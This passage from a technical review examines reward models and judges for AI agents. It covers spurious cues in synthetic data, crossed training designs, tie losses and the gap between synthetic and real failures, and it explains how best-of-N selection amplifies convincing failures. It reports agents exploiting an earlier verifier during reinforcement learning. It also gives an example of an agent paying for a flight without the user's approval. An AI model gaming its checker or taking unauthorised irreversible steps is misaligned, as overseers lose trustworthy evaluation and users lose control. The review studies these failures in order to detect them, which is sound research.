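Li and colleagues also used the reward models to choose among 64 answers to each question, and GPT-4o graded the choices. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions about pictures, answers scored 73.3 without selection, 69.6 when the ordinary POVID model selected them, and 73.8 when the reweighted model did. On another test, MM-Vet, the ordinary RLHF-V model lowered the score from 43.4 to 39.9, while the reweighted model raised it to 44.5. Using a reward model that relies on spurious cues can therefore be worse than using none. The reweighted POVID model scored only 0.5 points above no selection on LLaVA-Bench, so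 reweighting prevented the damage there without making the reward model very useful.

### Agent failures built to resist cues

In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to keep superficial cues out of Plan-RewardBench, a test set for agents. It has 1,171 pairs of trajectories in which an agent calls software tools. The pairs cover planning (484), recovery from errors (361), requests that the available tools can't help with (275), and unsafe requests that the agent should refuse (51). Both trajectories in a pair have the same tools and user request.

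About 70% of the trajectories are unaltered attempts by various models. Another 8% come from rules that introduce a specific fault, such as dropping a constraint, miscalculating a budget or repeating a failed call unchanged. For the remaining 22%, a language model makes a small edit to a high-scoring trajectory, changing only the agent's messages to the user and keeping every tool call and result. In the shop, the agent might report a price of $35 when the tool returned $45. Both versions have the same number of steps and error messages, so a reward model can't use either count to tell which is worse.

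Wang and colleagues discard edits that introduce differences in length or formatting, and consider length when forming pairs. In the harder single-turn planning tasks, the preferred trajectories average 4,340 tokens and the rejected ones 4,355, including the request and tool descriptions. But in the refusal pairs the averages are 1,219 and 2,233, so length may still be a cue there. The small edits may also leave traces of the model that wrote them. The paper doesn't report a test with the user's request hidden, which would help show whether such cues remain.

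Language models also supplied the labels. A panel scored each trajectory, and a separate check compared the two members of each pair. Two people judged 291 pairs independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for refusals. This shows that people can agree on the answers, but the paper doesn't report how often the two judges' answers matched the benchmark's labels.

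The average in this table gives equal weight to seven groups of pairs, four of them planning tasks. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Average | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus (prompted) | 70.0% | 68.8% | 73.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5 (prompted) | 68.5% | 45.8% | 69.4% | 84.8% |
| Inf-ORM 70B (reward model) | 69.2% | 65.0% | 69.8% | 58.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (reward model) | 66.5% | 61.4% | 75.4% | 56.9% |
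| QRM-Gemma 27B (reward model) | 52.8% | 49.1% | 49.3% | 54.9% |

Qwen-Plus had the best average of the 21 judges. The six models that give each trajectory a single score, as *ARMAP*'s do, were right on 49% to 59% of the refusal pairs. With only 51 pairs, that is hard to distinguish from guessing. These six were general-purpose reward models, so their results don't predict how well a model trained on agent failures would do.

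The mistakes suggest that judges reward visible activity. When no tool was needed, they often preferred an agent that made pointless calls to one that answered directly. They gave credit for retrying after an error even if the agent repeated the same failing call. When a user changed the request midway, weaker judges favoured the agent that had completed the original plan. These patterns come from reading examples, and the paper doesn't report how common each one is.

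Wang and colleagues also had five of the judges choose among four attempts by a Qwen3-32B agent on BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark. Random choice scored 49.3, and perfect choice would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus reached 55.1, or 48% of the possible gain, and Skywork's reward model reached 52.1, or 23%. A small Llama model that scored 50.7% on Plan-RewardBench got 49.4, about the same as random choice. Performance on the pairs therefore roughly predicted how well the judges chose among attempts, though five judges is a small sample.

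### Crossing intents and trajectories

A developer can also arrange the training data so that cues in the intent alone or the trajectory alone can't produce the right ranking. A crossed design uses two intents and two trajectories, where each trajectory fulfils only its own intent. Let x₁ be "buy a blue canvas shoe under $40" and x₂ be "buy a grey canvas shoe under $40". In h₁ the agent buys the blue shoe for $35, and in h₂ it buys the grey one for $35.

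Suppose a reward model ignores the match and computes f(x) + g(h). To rank the trajectories correctly for x₁, it needs

f(x₁) + g(h₁) > f(x₁) + g(h₂), so g(h₁) > g(h₂).

For intent x₂, ranking the trajectories correctly requires g(h₂) > g(h₁), which contradicts the first condition, g(h₁) > g(h₂). Comparing the two intents for one trajectory leads to the same contradiction, since h₁ requires f(x₁) > f(x₂) and h₂ requires the reverse. At most two of the four comparisons can therefore be right.

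For example, suppose the agent sounds more confident when it buys the blue shoe, so g(h₁) = 2 and g(h₂) = 0.5. Suppose also that the model slightly favours the wording of the grey request, so f(x₁) = 0 and f(x₂) = 1. The scores are then:

| Intent | Agent buys the blue shoe | Agent buys the grey shoe |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a blue canvas shoe under $40 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Buy a grey canvas shoe under $40 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

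The blue purchase scores higher in both rows, although it should score lower in the second. Adding a bonus greater than 1.5 to the two matching combinations corrects this. Training has the same effect. Without a bonus, the pairwise losses for the two rows add up to −ln σ(δ) − ln σ(−δ), where δ = g(h₁) − g(h₂). This sum is lowest when δ = 0, so the loss can fall further only if the model uses the match.

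*ARMAP*'s pairs fill one row of such a table, and counterfactual relabelling fills one column. A developer can fill the whole table by running an agent on two requests that differ in a single condition and keeping the runs if both succeed. Nobody has to alter any actions, so the failures contain no artificial errors or detours.

Each trajectory must fail the other intent. If x₁ were "buy a canvas shoe under $40", the grey purchase would fulfil both requests and one of the four labels would be wrong. This is likely when hindsight relabelling produces vague intents. If each label has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, all four are right only 89% of the time. The safest intents contradict each other on something the order page records, such as colour or size.

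The design doesn't remove cues that depend on the combination of intent and trajectory. If x₂ asked for a desk lamp, a model could get all four comparisons right from the topic alone. It could also get them right by matching phrases if the generator copied each intent's wording from its own trajectory. Crossed data lack unfinished attempts, because every trajectory succeeds at something. A reward model would need other examples to learn that putting a shoe in the basket isn't the same as buying it.

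### Training a model to ignore cues

The evidence for several other remedies comes only from written answers, not agent trajectories. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tests one such method, *Crome*, on chat data. A language model lists qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them. Each original answer is paired with its rewrite, and these pairs train the reward model to notice real differences in quality.

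Further pairs train the reward model to ignore everything else. Each pair has two answers, an unrelated question and a tie label. The loss, −½[ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)], is lowest when the score gap d is zero. For agents, this would mean scoring both shoe purchases against "book a table for four" and training the scores to be equal. This method turns the swap test into training data, and the developer doesn't need to know what the cue is. But both trajectories must fail the unrelated intent equally, and such easy mismatches don't teach the model to reject near misses.

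With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, *Crome* scored 85.5% on RewardBench, compared with 79.1% for plain pairwise training and 83.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. On the hard chat comparisons, however, it scored 65.8%, below RRM's 69.2%. Srivastava and colleagues also tested a version of *Crome* that compares two answers at once. When inputs were altered without changing their meaning, its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to the original inputs, nearly as much as RRM's 21.5% drop. Adding any of the kinds of tie the researchers tried gave more robust results than using the rewritten answers alone.

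In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) make a tie by changing a known cue in a preferred answer while trying to preserve its substance. An agent version might pair a successful purchase with the same purchase after rewording the agent's thoughts. A tie has more effect on training when the scores of its two trajectories are further apart. The slope of the tie loss is ½ tanh(d/2), where d is the gap between the scores, so the slope is zero when the scores are equal, 0.05 when the gap is 0.2, and 0.45 when the gap is 3.

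Moya and colleagues select ties (pairs labelled as equally good) either by estimating how much each one would reduce reliance on cues or by choosing those with the largest gaps. They report that selected ties reduce this reliance about as much as a larger random set. They trained policies directly on preferences rather than training separate reward models, but the tie loss has the same form. For agents, choosing large gaps risks favouring mislabelled ties, because a good reward model will give the two versions very different scores if an edit accidentally removes something that matters.

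Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use similar edits to decide how much each pair should count. Fixed rules change the formatting, wordiness or tone of the preferred answer, and the method measures how far the gap moves and how often the preference flips. The pair's weight is

w = max(0.1, 1 − s),

where s is the average movement of the gap plus a penalty for flips. A pair whose gap moves by 0.6 without flipping gets a weight of 0.4. The method measures this repeatedly during training, because a model's reliance on a cue changes as it learns.

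On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can see past style, a model with 4 billion parameters improved from 69.0% to 73.1%, and one with 8 billion from 72.2% to 74.2%. On the hardest comparisons, the smaller model rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, which is no better than random guessing. The timing of the weight calculation mattered a great deal, as weights calculated once before training gave 66.4% overall, worse than using no weights. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their edits sometimes alter useful content and that they edit only the preferred answer. If a cue affects every pair equally, all the weights fall together and the balance of the training data doesn't change.

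Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, require the developer to name the cues. Their method, PRISM, treats changes such as making an answer longer or more flattering as a mathematical group of transformations that should leave the reward unchanged. A program measures length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as flattery. The loss for each pair is

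−ln σ(d − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σ cⱼ²,

where K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar cues and close to 0 when they differ. Subtracting it makes training demand a slightly larger gap when the cues can't explain the preference. Each cⱼ is the correlation between the reward and one cue across a batch of examples, and the last term pushes these correlations towards zero. Both λ values stay at or below 0.1.

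PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for a plain reward model with the same base, Llama-3 8B. Its rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery on RM-Bench. But PRISM got only 46.9% of that benchmark's hardest comparisons right, so removing these correlations didn't make it reliable when style is misleading. GPT-4o also rated helpfulness, and penalising a correlation between reward and helpfulness would work against the purpose of a reward model.

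Choosing which cues to remove is even harder with agent data. In *PROGRM*, failures tend to run longer than successes, so even a perfect reward model would tend to give long runs lower scores. Penalising the overall correlation between score and length would therefore push the model away from correct judgements. Penalising the correlation separately among successes and among failures would avoid this, because a perfect model would not favour short runs within either group.

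### Removing the agent's thoughts

Deleting a cue from the input is simpler than training a model to ignore it. The agent's thoughts are an obvious candidate for deletion, because they can contain false claims of success and the generator's characteristic phrasing. A reward model can usually judge a purchase without them, from the actions and pages.

Two groups have left the agent's reasoning out of what the reward model sees. Song and colleagues' reward model judges only a video of the screen, and in Jain and colleagues' tests on software agents, leaving out the thoughts apparently did little harm to performance. Neither result shows how much less the reward model relied on spurious cues. The agent's final reply has to stay when the user asked a question, because it is what the user receives. Error messages, detours and differences in length also stay in the record. After removing the thoughts,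 the developer should therefore repeat the test with the intent hidden, to see whether the actions and pages still reveal which trajectory is the success.

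## The gap between synthetic and real trajectories

A reward model trained on clean, correctly labeled data can still misjudge agents in use, because the trajectories it scores differ from the ones it trained on. The intents can differ, since users don't phrase requests the way a generator does. The failures can differ, since an agent's own mistakes don't look like those inserted by a generator or a program. The policies can differ, since developers often score a newer agent than the one that supplied the training data. Fixing one difference leaves the others in place. For example, running the current agent on generated requests produces natural mistakes, but the requests still don't come from users.

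### Requests from users

Generated intents tend to be complete. "Buy a blue canvas shoe under $40" contains most of what a judge needs, whereas a user may write "get me some blue shoes" and expect the agent to ask about the size. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts such requests into eight kinds, according to whether the user permitted the irreversible step (such as paying), gave all the details of the task, and supplied the personal information that the site requires. "Please book me a flight" lacks all three, so the agent should ask for each missing detail and then for permission to submit.

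A reward model trained only on complete intents isn't taught to reward those questions. If the agent picks a flight and pays for it without asking, the confirmation page looks like a success. Hindsight relabelling could even turn this run into a positive example. The generator would rewrite the request to name the flight the agent chose, and the data would no longer show that the user hadn't approved it.

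To get varied tasks for training web agents, Awadallah and colleagues have a language model read a summary of a website and propose tasks for it. Their program samples the complexity, phrasing style and feasibility of each task, and the model adds an aim and a persona, such as a busy professional. A tracker records how often each value has come up. A language-model judge then rejects tasks without a clear goal but keeps vague ones that a user might plausibly write.

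A varied set of synthetic requests doesn't show how often real users make each kind of request. Suppose a reward model judges 90% of runs correctly when the request is complete and 50% when it is incomplete. If 5% of test requests are incomplete, the model's accuracy on the test is 88%, but if 40% of real users' requests are incomplete, its accuracy in use is 74%. A developer with a sample of real requests can correct the proportions. Relabelled intents need a further correction because they over-represent tasks that agents already complete.

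### Inserted mistakes and natural ones

Few studies test one model on both synthetic and natural mistakes. In an early one, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI had people insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They trained CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code, on these bugs and tested it on both inserted bugs and bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. On the natural bugs, annotators preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. Training on inserted mistakes therefore carried over to natural ones to a useful degree. But people chose and placed those bugs carefully, so the result may not extend to failures that a program creates by cutting trajectories short.

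For agents, the closest evidence comes from test sets that mix synthetic and real trajectories. Song and colleagues' reward model, for instance, beat the best commercial model overall but trailed it on the real trajectories.

*ARE* (2025), a paper from Meta on simulated environments for agents, warns about the same problem in testing. Its verifier checks an agent's run on a simulated phone by comparing the agent's "write" actions, such as sending an email, with a human annotator's list of correct ones. The developers first tested the verifier by altering correct lists in ways they knew would preserve or break the solution. The paper cautions that such tests catch only the behaviour the developers anticipated, and that altered trajectories may not resemble a real agent's.

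The developers therefore hand-labelled 450 runs from agents built on various models. The verifier agreed with the human labels on 98% of them, and 99% of the runs it accepted were real successes. When the same language model instead judged each run from a single prompt containing all the criteria and actions, it agreed with the human labels on 72% of the runs, and only 53% of the runs it accepted were successes. The verifier's advantage depends on having an annotated solution for every task, but developers can test any reward model this way by labelling a few hundred real runs.

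*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how natural mistakes differ from those in existing data. The researchers collected about 1,500 trajectories from 12 agents on OSWorld and had a vision-language model classify the errors. For 300 failed runs, annotators also marked the earliest step at which someone could have identified the mistake. The researchers then applied the same procedure to three policy training sets, including AgentNet, one of the collections Song and colleagues used.

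The training sets consisted mostly of low-level slips, such as clicking the wrong spot, and errors that people often make. The agents' own failures often combined a misreading of the screen with a bad plan. Mistakes in the training sets also tended to be visible at once, while many of the agents' mistakes became visible only several steps later. In the shop, an agent might set a filter to children's shoes on its third action and then do everything else correctly. The order page would show a blue canvas shoe for $35, and the reason it won't fit would be visible only in the filter setting, many screens earlier.

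Errors become harder to repair the longer an agent continues after making them. Bu and colleagues built 1,216 test cases in which an agent takes over a run after a mistake. Qwen3-VL-Plus, a commercial model, completed 55.1% of the tasks when it took over immediately after the mistake and 33.5% when it took over five steps later. GPT-5.1's completion rate fell from 23.4% to 11.2%, and it detected the error on taking over in only 33.9% of cases. These tests measure agents rather than reward models, but a reward model also has to detect the error.

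Many generated failures are easier to spot than real ones. A truncated run is visibly unfinished at its last step, and a nonsensical command is obvious immediately. A generator could insert a plausible mistake early and let the run continue, but the developer would then have to execute the later actions.

### Failures by a stronger agent

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on what happens when the agent changes. The paper studied multimodal language models that judge agents from screenshots and found that they tend to approve flawed runs, which it calls agreement bias. Across 14 models and about 1,300 web and desktop runs, the judges accepted 80% to 96% of the successes but caught only 34% to 78% of the failures. In a test on web tasks, taking a majority vote over eight answers raised the share of failures caught from 47% to 48%.

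They then kept the web tasks and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same and changed the model behind the agent:

| Model behind the agent | Tasks the agent completed | Failures the judge caught | Judge's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 63% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33% | 63% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 47% | 65% |

The judge missed more than half of the strongest agent's failures. Its overall accuracy fell much less than the share of failures it caught, partly because the strongest agent succeeded more often and the judge accepts most successes. A developer who tracked only accuracy could overlook the increase in missed failures.

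In the last row, the judge and the agent use the same model, so the judge might have favoured output like its own. But the pattern was the same when Gemini 2.0 Flash was the judge: it caught 42% of the GPT-4o agent's failures and 28% of the Gemini 2.5 agent's.

Weak agents fail in obvious ways. Andrade and colleagues point out that some failures in *AgentRewardBench* are endless loops or "page not found" errors, some of which come from bugs in the test software. In OSWorld, judges caught 89% of the failures in runs longer than 30 steps but only 41% in runs of up to ten steps, because an agent that runs for that long has usually strayed far from its task. A better agent told to buy the cheapest phone case might open the first search result and add that case to the basket without comparing prices, and every page would look normal.

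These judges were prompted, and nobody appears to have run the same experiment on a reward model trained with generated failures. The weaker *ARMAP* models would fit the pattern, since they helped the small policies but, with Llama 70B as the policy, did worse than a single sample.

Andrade and colleagues removed part of the bias by changing the prompt. They first showed the judge only the task and the opening screenshot, and asked how people usually accomplish such a task. The judge then evaluated the run with its own description in view. With this change, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 71% of the strongest agent's failures, up from 47%, but accepted 84% of successes, down from 90%. When asked for the description and the verdict in one response, it caught only 49% of the failures, apparently because it fitted its description to the run it was judging.

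### Learning from an agent's own attempts

A developer can avoid inserting mistakes by training the reward model on an agent's own attempts. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this with WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, three environments that score finished attempts automatically. They trained a LLaMA-3-8B policy on 3,138 expert demonstrations, then had it explore other tasks from the same environments.

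For each task, they built a search tree. The program goes down the tree by choosing, at each level, the state s with the highest value of

V(s) + c · √(ln N(parent) / (1 + N(s))),

where V(s) is the average outcome so far from state s, N counts visits, and c is 0.5. The second term favours states that the search has rarely visited. At the end of the branch, the policy proposes five actions, and the program runs the task to its end once from each resulting state. The outcomes then update the averages along the branch. If three of five runs from the blue shoe's product page end in the right purchase, that page gets a value of 0.6.

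After 40 rounds, Xia and colleagues dropped states with fewer than three visits and trained the reward model to predict the value V(s) of the rest, minimising squared error. The label for an unfinished trajectory therefore measures how well LLaMA-3-8B tends to do from that point. A stronger agent might recover from a state where LLaMA-3-8B usually can't, so the labels could have made the reward model less accurate when scoring other policies.

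In practice, the model transferred well. The table compares greedy decoding with choosing the best of five attempts. The smaller policy here is the original LLaMA-3-8B, without training on the demonstrations:

| Environment | 8B, greedy | 8B, best of 5 | 70B, greedy | 70B, best of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 57.8 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 69.5 |
| ALFWorld | 51.1 | 67.7 | 63.4 | 86.9 |
| ScienceWorld | 48.5 | 50.1 | 51.1 | 78.8 |
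| BabyAI | 52.1 | 70.6 | 62.6 | 72.0 |
| Jericho | 22.5 | 30.0 | 31.7 | 43.0 |
| PDDL | 37.7 | 33.3 | 64.1 | 67.9 |
| Maze | 52.0 | 80.0 | 76.0 | 96.0 |
| Tool queries | 76.1 | 82.1 | 81.9 | 84.6 |
| Tool operations | 41.6 | 43.9 | 44.9 | 45.9 |
| Weighted average | 52.7 | 61.5 | 62.4 | 74.9 |

The average gain was 8.8 points for the smaller policy and about 12.6 for the larger one, although the reward model was not trained on any attempts by the larger one. It also had no training data from the last six environments. The only drop in score was for the smaller policy on PDDL, a set of planning puzzles. As with *ARMAP*, gains over greedy decoding don't isolate the reward model's contribution.

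Xia and colleagues report a gain of 27.7 points on ScienceWorld with the 70B policy, whereas in *ARMAP* best-of-N barely improved on greedy decoding with a model of that size. Natural failures may explain part of the difference, but they also used true outcomes as labels, far more data and a different version of the policy. A fair test would be to train the same reward model on each kind of data.

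Unlike generating failures, this method requires an environment that scores every finished run and lets the program return to earlier states. With five actions in each of 40 rounds, one task can take up to 200 runs, though merging identical actions lowers the number. The full search may be unnecessary. With about 4,000 of the 353,000 states, the method reached an average score of 57.6 and kept more than half of its gain over greedy decoding.

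It is also unclear how closely the reward model checks what happened. When Xia and colleagues removed both the agent's thoughts and the environment's responses, leaving mainly the task and the actions, the average fell only from 61.5 to 58.3. A model can apparently predict much of an agent's success from its actions. That works for choosing among ordinary attempts, but it may not catch an agent that completes every step of a purchase but buys the wrong shoe.

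### How selection widens the gap

Choosing the attempts with the highest scores makes rare scoring errors common among the chosen attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts, and 5% of its failures outscore every success, perhaps because they end on a convincing confirmation page, while the rest score below every success. These high-scoring failures then make up 0.7 × 5% = 3.5% of all attempts.

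Best-of-N returns a success if the N attempts include at least one success and no convincing failure. If the attempts are independent, the chance of no convincing failure is 0.965^N. That includes the cases in which all N attempts are ordinary failures, which have a chance of 0.665^N. The chance of returning a success is therefore

0.965^N − 0.665^N.

A perfect reward model would return a success with a chance of 1 − 0.7^N:

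| Attempts (N) | This reward model | Perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 7 | 72% | 92% |
| 10 | 68% | 97% |
| 34 | 30% | over 99% |
| 100 | 3% | over 99% |

The success rate peaks when the reward model chooses among seven attempts. With 34, it is no better than with a single attempt, and with 100, the model nearly always picks a convincing failure. Yet the same model ranks a random success above a random failure 95% of the time, so it would score very well on a test made of such pairs.

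Synthetic data makes such failures more likely, because the reward model isn't trained on mistakes that the data generator never produced. If 0.5% of failures were convincing instead of 5%, best-of-100 would succeed far more often, 70% of the time. The illustration is pessimistic because it assumes the same rate for every task. If convincing failures occur on only a tenth of the tasks, they can cause a wrong choice only on that tenth.

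Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for written answers in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller ones on its labels, and chose answers by the smaller models' scores. As selection became stronger, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose more slowly and could eventually fall. For best-of-N, they fitted the stand-in's score with

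d(α − βd), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N).

Here d measures how far selection moves the answers from the policy's usual output, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Because d rises only from 1.2 for ten attempts to 1.9 for a hundred, the fitted decline is much gentler than the one in the table, where a few failures score higher than every success.

There is less evidence from agents. When Xia and colleagues increased the number of attempts on PDDL from 8 to 128, their main reward model's choices kept improving. Another version, which derives its scores from the probabilities of a model trained on final outcomes, made worse choices once the number of attempts was large enough.

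*SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested prompted judges on real runs of tasks such as office work, finance and software engineering. The judges often accepted plausible failures. The reported precision and recall imply that GPT-5.2 accepted about 51% of the failures and 47% of the successes. A single attempt succeeded 22.9% of the time, and the attempt GPT-5.2 chose from ten succeeded 22.3% of the time. Two other judges did best when choosing from five attempts and worse when choosing from ten.

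These results don't reproduce the collapse in the table, because Han and colleagues picked at random among the accepted runs instead of taking the highest-scoring one, so one very convincing failure can't be selected every time. With many attempts, the success rate approaches the share of true successes among accepted runs, so a judge that accepts successes and failures at about the same rate gives no improvement over a single attempt. The test also covered only 14 tasks with about 15 runs each, so the small declines could be due to chance.

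The improved judge follows written instructions for inspecting a run's files and records. A language model revised these instructions after studying the judge's errors on other real runs. With the instructions, the judge wrongly accepted 71 of 156 failed runs, down from 105 without them, and using it to choose among ten attempts raised the success rate from 33.9% to 45.5%. But its accuracy was 58.6%, and rejecting every run would have scored 77%. A judge can evidently help choose among attempts even if it is poor at deciding whether a single attempt succeeded.

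Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because it trains the policy to produce whatever scores well. *ARE* reports that agents exploited an earlier version of its verifier during such training, so the verifier now also checks whether the agents' messages make sense overall.

### Training with unlabelled real trajectories

Unlabelled real trajectories are much easier to collect than labelled ones, since an agent in use produces them all the time. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses unlabelled examples to adapt a reward model to data that differs from its labelled training set. For agents, the synthetic pairs would be the labelled set and real runs would be the unlabelled examples.

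Their model turns each example into an embedding and adds two outputs. One is the reward, which the labelled pairs train with the usual pairwise loss. The other is a critic, c, which training adjusts to make

W = (average of c over labelled examples) − (average of c over unlabelled examples)

as large as possible, with a limit on how steeply c can change. The result estimates the distance between the two sets of embeddings. The rest of the model trains to make W small, so the embeddings lose the features that distinguish the sets while keeping those that predict the preferred answer. Wu and Choudhury give a bound in support: the error on the new data is at most the error on the labelled data plus (K/2) times the distance, where K limits how steeply the reward can change.

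One experiment resembles the move from synthetic to real data. A language model rewrote Reddit posts in clean, formal English, and the reward model trained on labelled clean posts and unlabelled originals. It scored 70.3% accuracy on the originals, compared with 67.1% for training on clean posts alone and about 73% for training on labelled originals. The method closed somewhat more than half of the gap. In a harder test, which moved from short arguments to full student essays, the method raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.52 to 0.58, far below the 0.86 from training on labelled essays.

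Rewriting a post changes its style but hardly changes which answer is better. Natural agent failures differ from inserted ones in substance, so the essay result may be the better guide. The method could also place the embeddings of real failures among those of synthetic successes, because it compares the two sets as wholes and the distance between them would be just as small. This is more likely when the success rates differ. If half of the synthetic trajectories succeed but only 30% of the real ones do, the two sets can match fully only if some real failures resemble synthetic successes. Wu and Choudhury tested the method on text preferences, and whether it helps with agents is an open question.

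### Adding real failures and testing on them

A more direct remedy is to add labelled real failures to the synthetic data. Sandboxed copies of websites make these failures easier to label. Awadallah and colleagues used a coding agent to build six such copies, including an email service, a calendar and a marketplace, and reset the database between runs. For tasks that change something, a program lists every database row that changed, and a language model checks the changes against the task. An order for the wrong item would appear in the database whatever the agent claimed. But the copies are also synthetic, and lack some of the unexpected behaviour of live sites.

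The tree that Bu and colleagues build for training policies could also supply useful pairs. Starting from a successful run, their program looks for states where the agent is likely to go wrong and continues from there. It chooses the state with the highest value of

(1 − r) + c · √(ln(V_parent + 1) / (V + 1)),

where r is the share of the agent's proposed actions that a critic model considers correct, and V counts earlier visits. If the new branch fails, it has the same beginning as the success and departs from it through a mistake of the agent's own. This is a natural near miss. The remaining weakness is the outcome label, which comes from a prompted judge that agreed with human annotators 90% of the time.

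Labeling real trajectories with a lenient judge could undo the benefit of using them. In Andrade and colleagues' test, the strongest agent completed 47% of its tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, accepted 90% of that agent's successes and 53% of its failures, so about 40% of the runs it accepted were failures. A developer who used the accepted runs as positives would teach the reward model to approve natural mistakes. The training mixture also needs real successes as well as real failures, or the reward model could learn to treat every real-looking trajectory as a failure.

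The mixture becomes outdated as the policy improves, so the developer has to collect new attempts. Labels are most useful on the attempts that the reward model selects. In the illustration above, labelling 100 winners of best-of-10 would reveal about 30 convincing failures, compared with three or four among 100 random attempts. The transfer from LLaMA-3-8B to a 70B policy suggests that a reward model doesn't always need new data for a new agent, but the developer can only find out by testing it on that agent.

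That test needs real requests, attempts by the current agent and labels from people. Plan-RewardBench is only a partial substitute, because language models supplied its labels. With 200 failures from each of two agents, the share that a reward model catches has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points per agent, which is small enough to detect a drop like the one from 63% to 47%. Sun and colleagues' annotators needed 47 minutes per trajectory. At that rate, labelling 400 failures would take over 300 hours, plus the time spent labelling the successes that turn up alongside them.

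A random sample like this can miss rare failures. If 0.5% of failures are convincing enough to outscore every success, a sample of 100 failures will include none of these 61% of the time. The developer should therefore also label a sample of the attempts that the reward model selects when choosing among as many attempts as it will in use. In Lee and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, however, a reward model's measured accuracy largely predicted how well it trained a policy.
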